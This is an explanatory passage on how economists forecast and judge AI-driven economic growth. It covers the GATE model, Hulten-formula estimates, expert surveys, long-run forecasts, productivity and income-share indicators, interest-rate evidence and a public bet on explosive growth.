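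The speed of automation depends mainly on what Epoch AI calls the FLOP gap. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the gap is how much more training computation AI needs to do every task than to start noticeably affecting the economy, measured in powers of ten. If the largest training run grew tenfold each year, counting improvements in software, full automation would come two years after the first noticeable effects with a gap of two, and eight years after with a gap of eight. Epoch AI is also highly uncertain about the computation needed for full automation, the cost of expanding the chip supply quickly, and the benefits of research that companies fail to capture, but it expects how easily displaced workers find other tasks to have only a modest effect on output growth.

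Research machines affect growth in GATE only through chips and software. Technology in the rest of the economy stays constant, so AI cannot discover a better battery or a cheaper way to build a robot. Growth therefore levels off after full automation, much as in Growiec's model. Epoch AI accepts that leaving out general research may make its estimates far too conservative. It did so partly because, for many parameter values, including general research would make growth accelerate towards infinity, and the model's planner could not compare possible futures. The plateau is partly a result of this constraint on solving the model, so it is weak evidence that growth would level off in reality.

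## How economists judge long-run forecasts of an AI-driven economy

Under its default settings, GATE predicts that the world economy will be growing by 30 percent a year by 2035. But its lead author, Ege Erdil, doesn't expect American growth to average that much over the next ten years, according to a comment quoted in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025). If a model's own author doesn't share its forecast, other people need some way to judge it. Economists have tried comparing forecasts, surveying experts, checking old predictions, watching economic data and market prices, and betting. Most of these methods provide little information about research capital.

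### The spread of published forecasts

Cunningham lists 14 studies from March 2023 to September 2025 on how much AI could add to annual growth. Twelve give figures between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points. The other two, Korinek and Suh's scenario and GATE, give 18 and 30 percentage points.

The list exaggerates the gap because it mixes different quantities. The two high figures are total growth rates that a model reaches once machines do much or all of the work. Most of the low ones are average productivity gains over about a decade.

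The twelve low forecasts are also similar partly because forecasters borrowed from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The Bank for International Settlements assumed a gain of 1.5 points a year, citing Goldman Sachs and a Brookings essay. Researchers at the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund adapted the economist Daron Acemoglu's method, and the IMF team kept his inputs almost unchanged.

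Most of the difference between the two groups comes from how much work they expect machines to take over. Acemoglu expects AI to affect 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years, and Goldman Sachs excludes outdoor and physical work. Korinek and Suh's scenario and GATE both lead to full automation.

Among the low forecasts, the Brookings essay by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek gives research the clearest role. They suppose that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive. Cognitive work is about 60 percent of the economy, so output rises by 18 percent over ten years. They also permanently add one percentage point to annual growth, because more productive cognitive workers innovate faster. After 20 years, productivity is about 90 percent higher than at the start, compared with 57 percent without the faster innovation and 33 percent without AI.

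The permanent extra percentage point of growth is hard to justify. It requires a spillover exponent φ of one, and even then 30 percent more research effort would raise growth of 1.5 percent by only 0.45 points. If φ is −2, the same increase in effort eventually leaves the stock of ideas 9 percent larger but growing no faster than before. The essay also treats innovation as thinking alone and makes no allowance for laboratories that can't keep up with the new ideas.

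### One formula, two answers

Acemoglu (2024) and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) used the same formula and reached answers ten times apart. It comes from a result by the economist Charles Hulten: when a task gets slightly cheaper, productivity rises by the saving times the task's share of GDP. For AI, this becomes

productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour's share

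MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool updated in November 2026, sets out the inputs side by side.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
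| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

No single input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences multiply. On a logarithmic scale, the share of exposed tasks accounts for nearly half of the gap, and the share of those tasks worth automating accounts for another third. Acemoglu's estimate of 23 percent for the second share comes from a study of computer vision, which is weak evidence about language models. Aghion and Bunel chose their values from their own reading of the literature. In their separate historical comparison, AI adds 0.8 points a year if it resembles the digital boom of the late 1990s and 1.3 if it resembles electrification in 1920s Europe.

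Better data on cost savings would not settle the matter. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed American adults and Anthropic staff. Among the adults who use AI at work, 26 percent said a task takes them a quarter of the time or less with AI. Even if every automated task saved 75 percent, Acemoglu's other inputs would give a gain of only 1.8 percent over ten years, because he expects firms to automate few tasks.

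The formula can't produce explosive growth, whatever numbers one enters. If AI could do every task, every task were worth automating and the saving were 100 percent, the result would be a one-time gain of 57 percent, which is labour's share. Spread over ten years, that is 4.6 percent a year. Hulten's result is also an approximation for small changes, so it is a poor guide to full automation. The formula has no term for research, so two economists could disagree completely about machines in laboratories and still get the same answer from it. The tool now also includes the three Anthropic scenarios, which use a variant without the 57 percent ceiling and range from 0.7 to 13.4 percent over six years.

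### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people's own expectations. It came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict and how to combine their predictions. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026 and took eight hours on average.

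Respondents forecast American growth twice, first taking into account everything they believed and then assuming that AI reaches a given level by 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI remains a capable assistant. In the "moderate" scenario, automated laboratories quickly improve solar cells and software agents finish five-day jobs. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their cost and reliability. It does years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

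On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The table shows their median forecasts of annual GDP growth.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
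| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

These growth forecasts are remarkably low for a world in which machines do most things better than people. The median economist expects such an economy to grow by 3.5 percent a year about 15 to 20 years after the machines arrive. Even Moll and Imas's sceptical baseline of 4 to 5 percent is higher. But 2.5 percent is already above most official forecasts. Of the nine that Karger and colleagues compared for 2025–2029, eight were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent.

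When economists explained their answers, they most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise measured productivity. The economists also pointed to ageing, trade wars, lower immigration, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. These are reasonable grounds for a low forecast to 2030, but they are less convincing for 2050. Adoption was slow partly because people had to reorganise their work around each new machine, and a robot that can help in any factory should require less reorganisation. However, machines that can do most tasks still can't do all of them, and the remaining tasks could hold growth down.

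The survey also asked about total factor productivity, the part of growth that more machines and more workers cannot explain. This allows a check on what kind of growth respondents had in mind. In an ordinary economy, where the machine stock grows in line with output,

output growth = productivity growth / labour's share + growth of the workforce

Economists' median forecast for productivity growth in 2045–2049 is 1.5 percent, or 2.5 percent under rapid AI. With a labour share of 60 percent, the formula gives GDP growth of 2.5 and 4.2 percent before any change in the workforce. Under rapid AI, economists also expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, which lowers the second figure by about half a point, to 3.7 percent. Their direct forecasts of GDP growth were close to these results, at 2.5 and 3.5 percent, even though the medians come from separate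 questions. The forecasts are therefore consistent with each other and with an economy that still depends on workers. If economists expected machines to replace workers and multiply, as in Growiec's model, their GDP forecasts would be far higher than productivity growth could explain.

A survey can detect beliefs about machine accumulation, but this one can't isolate beliefs about research capital, because its rapid scenario combines automated researchers with general-purpose robots and automated novelists and paralegals. Isolating those beliefs would require two scenarios that differ only in whether laboratories need human workers.

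The sample calls for some caution because only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. The economists who responded were younger and more European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known names. Reweighting for experience and region made little difference. The medians also do not show how uncertain the economists were. Under rapid AI, the typical economist's 10th-to-90th percentile range for growth in 2045–2049 was 1 to 7 percent. Some experts forecast growth well above 10 percent, but Karger and colleagues capped it at 10 percent when pooling the answers, so the pooled results do not show how high those forecasts went.

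### When the groups tried to agree

When Karger and colleagues broke down experts' disagreement about the long run, they found that most of it concerned what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less concerned how soon such AI would arrive. Cunningham has argued the opposite, that forecasters mostly accept the same economic logic and disagree about how capable AI will become.

Sacher and colleagues' results look more like Cunningham's account. In their survey, 91 percent of Anthropic's staff and 39 percent of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5 percent of American workers, expected it to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own job. But the two groups linked AI's effect on their own work to national unemployment in much the same way. Both findings may be right, because the surveys compared different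 people and outcomes. Anthropic's staff and the public seem to disagree mainly about AI's capabilities, while professional forecasters disagree mainly about economics.

Exchanging arguments has done little to bring the two sides' forecasts closer. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. According to Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the median superforecaster began at 5 percent and the median AI expert at 25 percent. The organisers shared each group's arguments with the other and rewarded participants for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the experts' median was still 25 percent but the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5 percent, widening the gap from fivefold to tenfold.

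The institute then had 22 people with opposing views spend 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise each other's arguments. Their forecasts did not converge either. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a disagreement about the danger AI poses to humanity. It therefore provides some evidence about how people argue over AI but very little about growth, although Asterisk Magazine treats it as more evidence about the growth debate.

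According to Asterisk Magazine, people sensibly stay close to their initial beliefs because the arguments are weak. Growth models seem to be an example. Jones and Tonetti's equations give anything from ordinary growth to infinite income, depending on assumptions that no one can yet check, so a reader can keep almost any prior belief by choosing assumptions that support it.

Superforecasters earned their record mainly on geopolitical questions, which weakens the case for giving their view more weight here. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that they and the public underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress more than anyone else did. AI experts were also too cautious, though less so. This is a good reason to distrust superforecasters' low odds of rapid AI, but it barely changes their growth forecast. A superforecaster who became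 certain of the rapid scenario would raise their growth forecast for 2045–2049 only from 2.5 to 4 percent.

### Forecasts for a century

Economists also make very long forecasts for reasons unrelated to AI, mostly to estimate the costs of climate change. One of the most careful is *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, which Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus published in 2018. They combined a survey of experts with a statistical model and estimated that world output per person would grow at a median rate of 2.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. They noted that this was much more uncertainty than existing forecasts allowed for.

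The uncertainty about growth is large when compounded over 90 years. Growth of 2.1 percent a year would make people 6.5 times as rich. Growth one standard deviation lower would make them 2.4 times as rich, and growth one standard deviation higher would make them 17 times as rich.

Sustained growth of 10 percent would be seven standard deviations above the median, which on a normal curve means it has practically no chance of happening. But a short burst of explosive growth would raise the century's average much less. Eighty years at 2 percent and ten years at 15 percent average out at 3.4 percent a year, only slightly more than one standard deviation above the median. These forecasts therefore leave more room for such a burst than they appear to.

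In *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*, Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson (2022) fit a single statistical model to output per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 and use it to simulate the next hundred years. They estimate that some poor countries catch up so slowly that a century may not be long enough. The range of their forecasts reflects how much growth varied over those 118 years.

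Nobody can score either forecast yet. Economists can fit such a model to the early decades of the data and check how well it predicts the later ones, but this tests the model only within one era. Extrapolating 2 percent growth would have worked well for the United States for 150 years, but extrapolating past growth in world output in 1750 would have missed the Industrial Revolution. Full automation would be a similar kind of change. The data include no economy in which machines did the research, so economists can't use them to estimate how fast such an economy would grow.

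Economists seem aware of the problem. In July 2026, over 200 economists and 16 Nobel laureates called for urgent action to understand AI's effects (Lichtenberg 2026, *'We are driving in the fog'*).

### Watching for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus also looks for warning signs in current data. He reasons that growth can explode only if computers and software easily replace other inputs. If they do, the economy should spend a growing share of its income on computing as it gets cheaper. Capital's share of income should rise towards 100 percent, and productivity should accelerate.

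Most of his tests did not indicate an approaching singularity. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising, but extrapolating those trends put the singularity roughly a century or more away.

Recent figures are similarly mixed:

- Total factor productivity in the United States grew by about 1 percent a year in the five years to 2025, by Karger and colleagues' figures. That is no acceleration.
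- Computers' share of business income has fallen since about 2000, as Jones and Tonetti found, when it should have risen.
- Labour's share of American business income fell from about 63 percent in 2000 to about 54 percent in late 2025, on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure. Capital's share has risen to match.

If the last trend continued, capital would earn 80 percent of income in a little over 90 years, much as Nordhaus projected. Part of the fall in labour's share may come from higher profit margins rather than from machines replacing people.

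Capital's share of income is probably the most useful of Nordhaus's indicators, because it would show the effects of automation much sooner than growth would. In the previous section's worked economy, if software is scarce, growth barely rises in the first five years after production is automated, so a test based on growth would not detect the change. Capital's share would show it sooner because machines would already be doing work that people used to be paid for.

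All of them concern the whole economy, and a society could automate its factories long before its laboratories. But the same reasoning would work for research. If staff's share of research spending fell as equipment and computing became cheaper, machines would probably be replacing researchers, and if it rose, machines and researchers would probably be complements. This method comes closest of those here to measuring how the models differ.

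### What interest rates can reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that long-term interest rates would be high if investors expected explosive growth. People who expect to be far richer later have little reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them higher interest rates. But real (inflation-adjusted) rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and colleagues conclude that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or markets are badly wrong. If markets are wrong, anyone who bets on rising rates can expect a profit.

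The earlier equation for saving, turned around, gives the size of the effect:

real interest rate = impatience + η × growth of consumption

Suppose impatience is 1 percent and η is 1. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the real interest rate is 3 percent. If growth jumps to 20 percent after 15 years, average growth over 30 years is 11 percent, and a 30-year bond should pay 12 percent a year after inflation. No government bond in a rich country pays close to that, so investors as a group are not confident of a boom.

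Investors might still think the boom quite possible. An investor who gives it a 20 percent chance values the bond as usual in the other 80 percent of cases, so the bond loses at most a fifth of its price. Over 30 years, that loss adds less than a percentage point to the annual interest rate.

| Chance of the boom | Real interest rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
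| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.0% |

Real interest rates move by this much for ordinary reasons. The yield on 30-year American inflation-protected bonds rose from about 1.5 percent in early 2023 to about 2.5 percent in mid-2025. In this example, a one-point rise would correspond to a 28 percent chance of a boom, but government deficits and central bank policy could explain the rise equally well. Interest rates are therefore good evidence against explosive growth being nearly certain, but they provide almost no evidence against a 10 or 20 percent chance of it.

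The argument also assumes that the people who buy bonds expect to share in the boom. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, wages fall by about 85 percent after full automation. Workers who expected this would save more today, which would push near-term rates down. Few investors hold a bond for the full 30 years, so its price may reflect expectations for the next few years more than for the distant future.

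Machines used in research affect interest rates only through growth. Bond prices could in principle reflect the faster growth these machines bring once production is automated. But investors would demand the same high rate if production had been automated earlier and people still ran the experiments, so economists could not use the rate alone to distinguish the two cases.

### A bet on 15 percent

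Moll's stake is only part of the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*. The optimists, who win if American output per person rises by 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033, have staked $60,000. The other side has staked $240,000, of which $200,000 is Andrew Ho's. Output per person counts only humans, even if official population statistics someday include AI systems. The bet pays out as soon as a quarter qualifies, and only the bettors' reputations secure it.

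A public bet has an advantage over a survey because it names a date and a data series, and someone will lose money. But the odds don't translate neatly into probabilities. The break-even chance of 20 percent is calculated in dollars, and although the payments rise with inflation, a dollar is worth less to someone who has become much richer. If a boom doubled everyone's income and halved the value of an extra dollar, the break-even chance would rise to one in three. Moll could therefore think explosive growth fairly likely and still be right to take the bet. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity chosen for its work on AI safety and similar risks, so their value depends on what such work could still achieve during a boom.

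The bet's threshold is close to the extreme scenario in Anthropic's model, where GDP per person grows by about 15 percent in 2030. The bettors have agreed to wait for the government's third estimate if the result falls between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, so a data revision might decide the bet even in that scenario. There, AI adds almost nothing to the stock of ideas, so the optimists could win with laboratories working much as they do now. They could also lose in 2033 even if research machines went on to transform growth in the 2040s.
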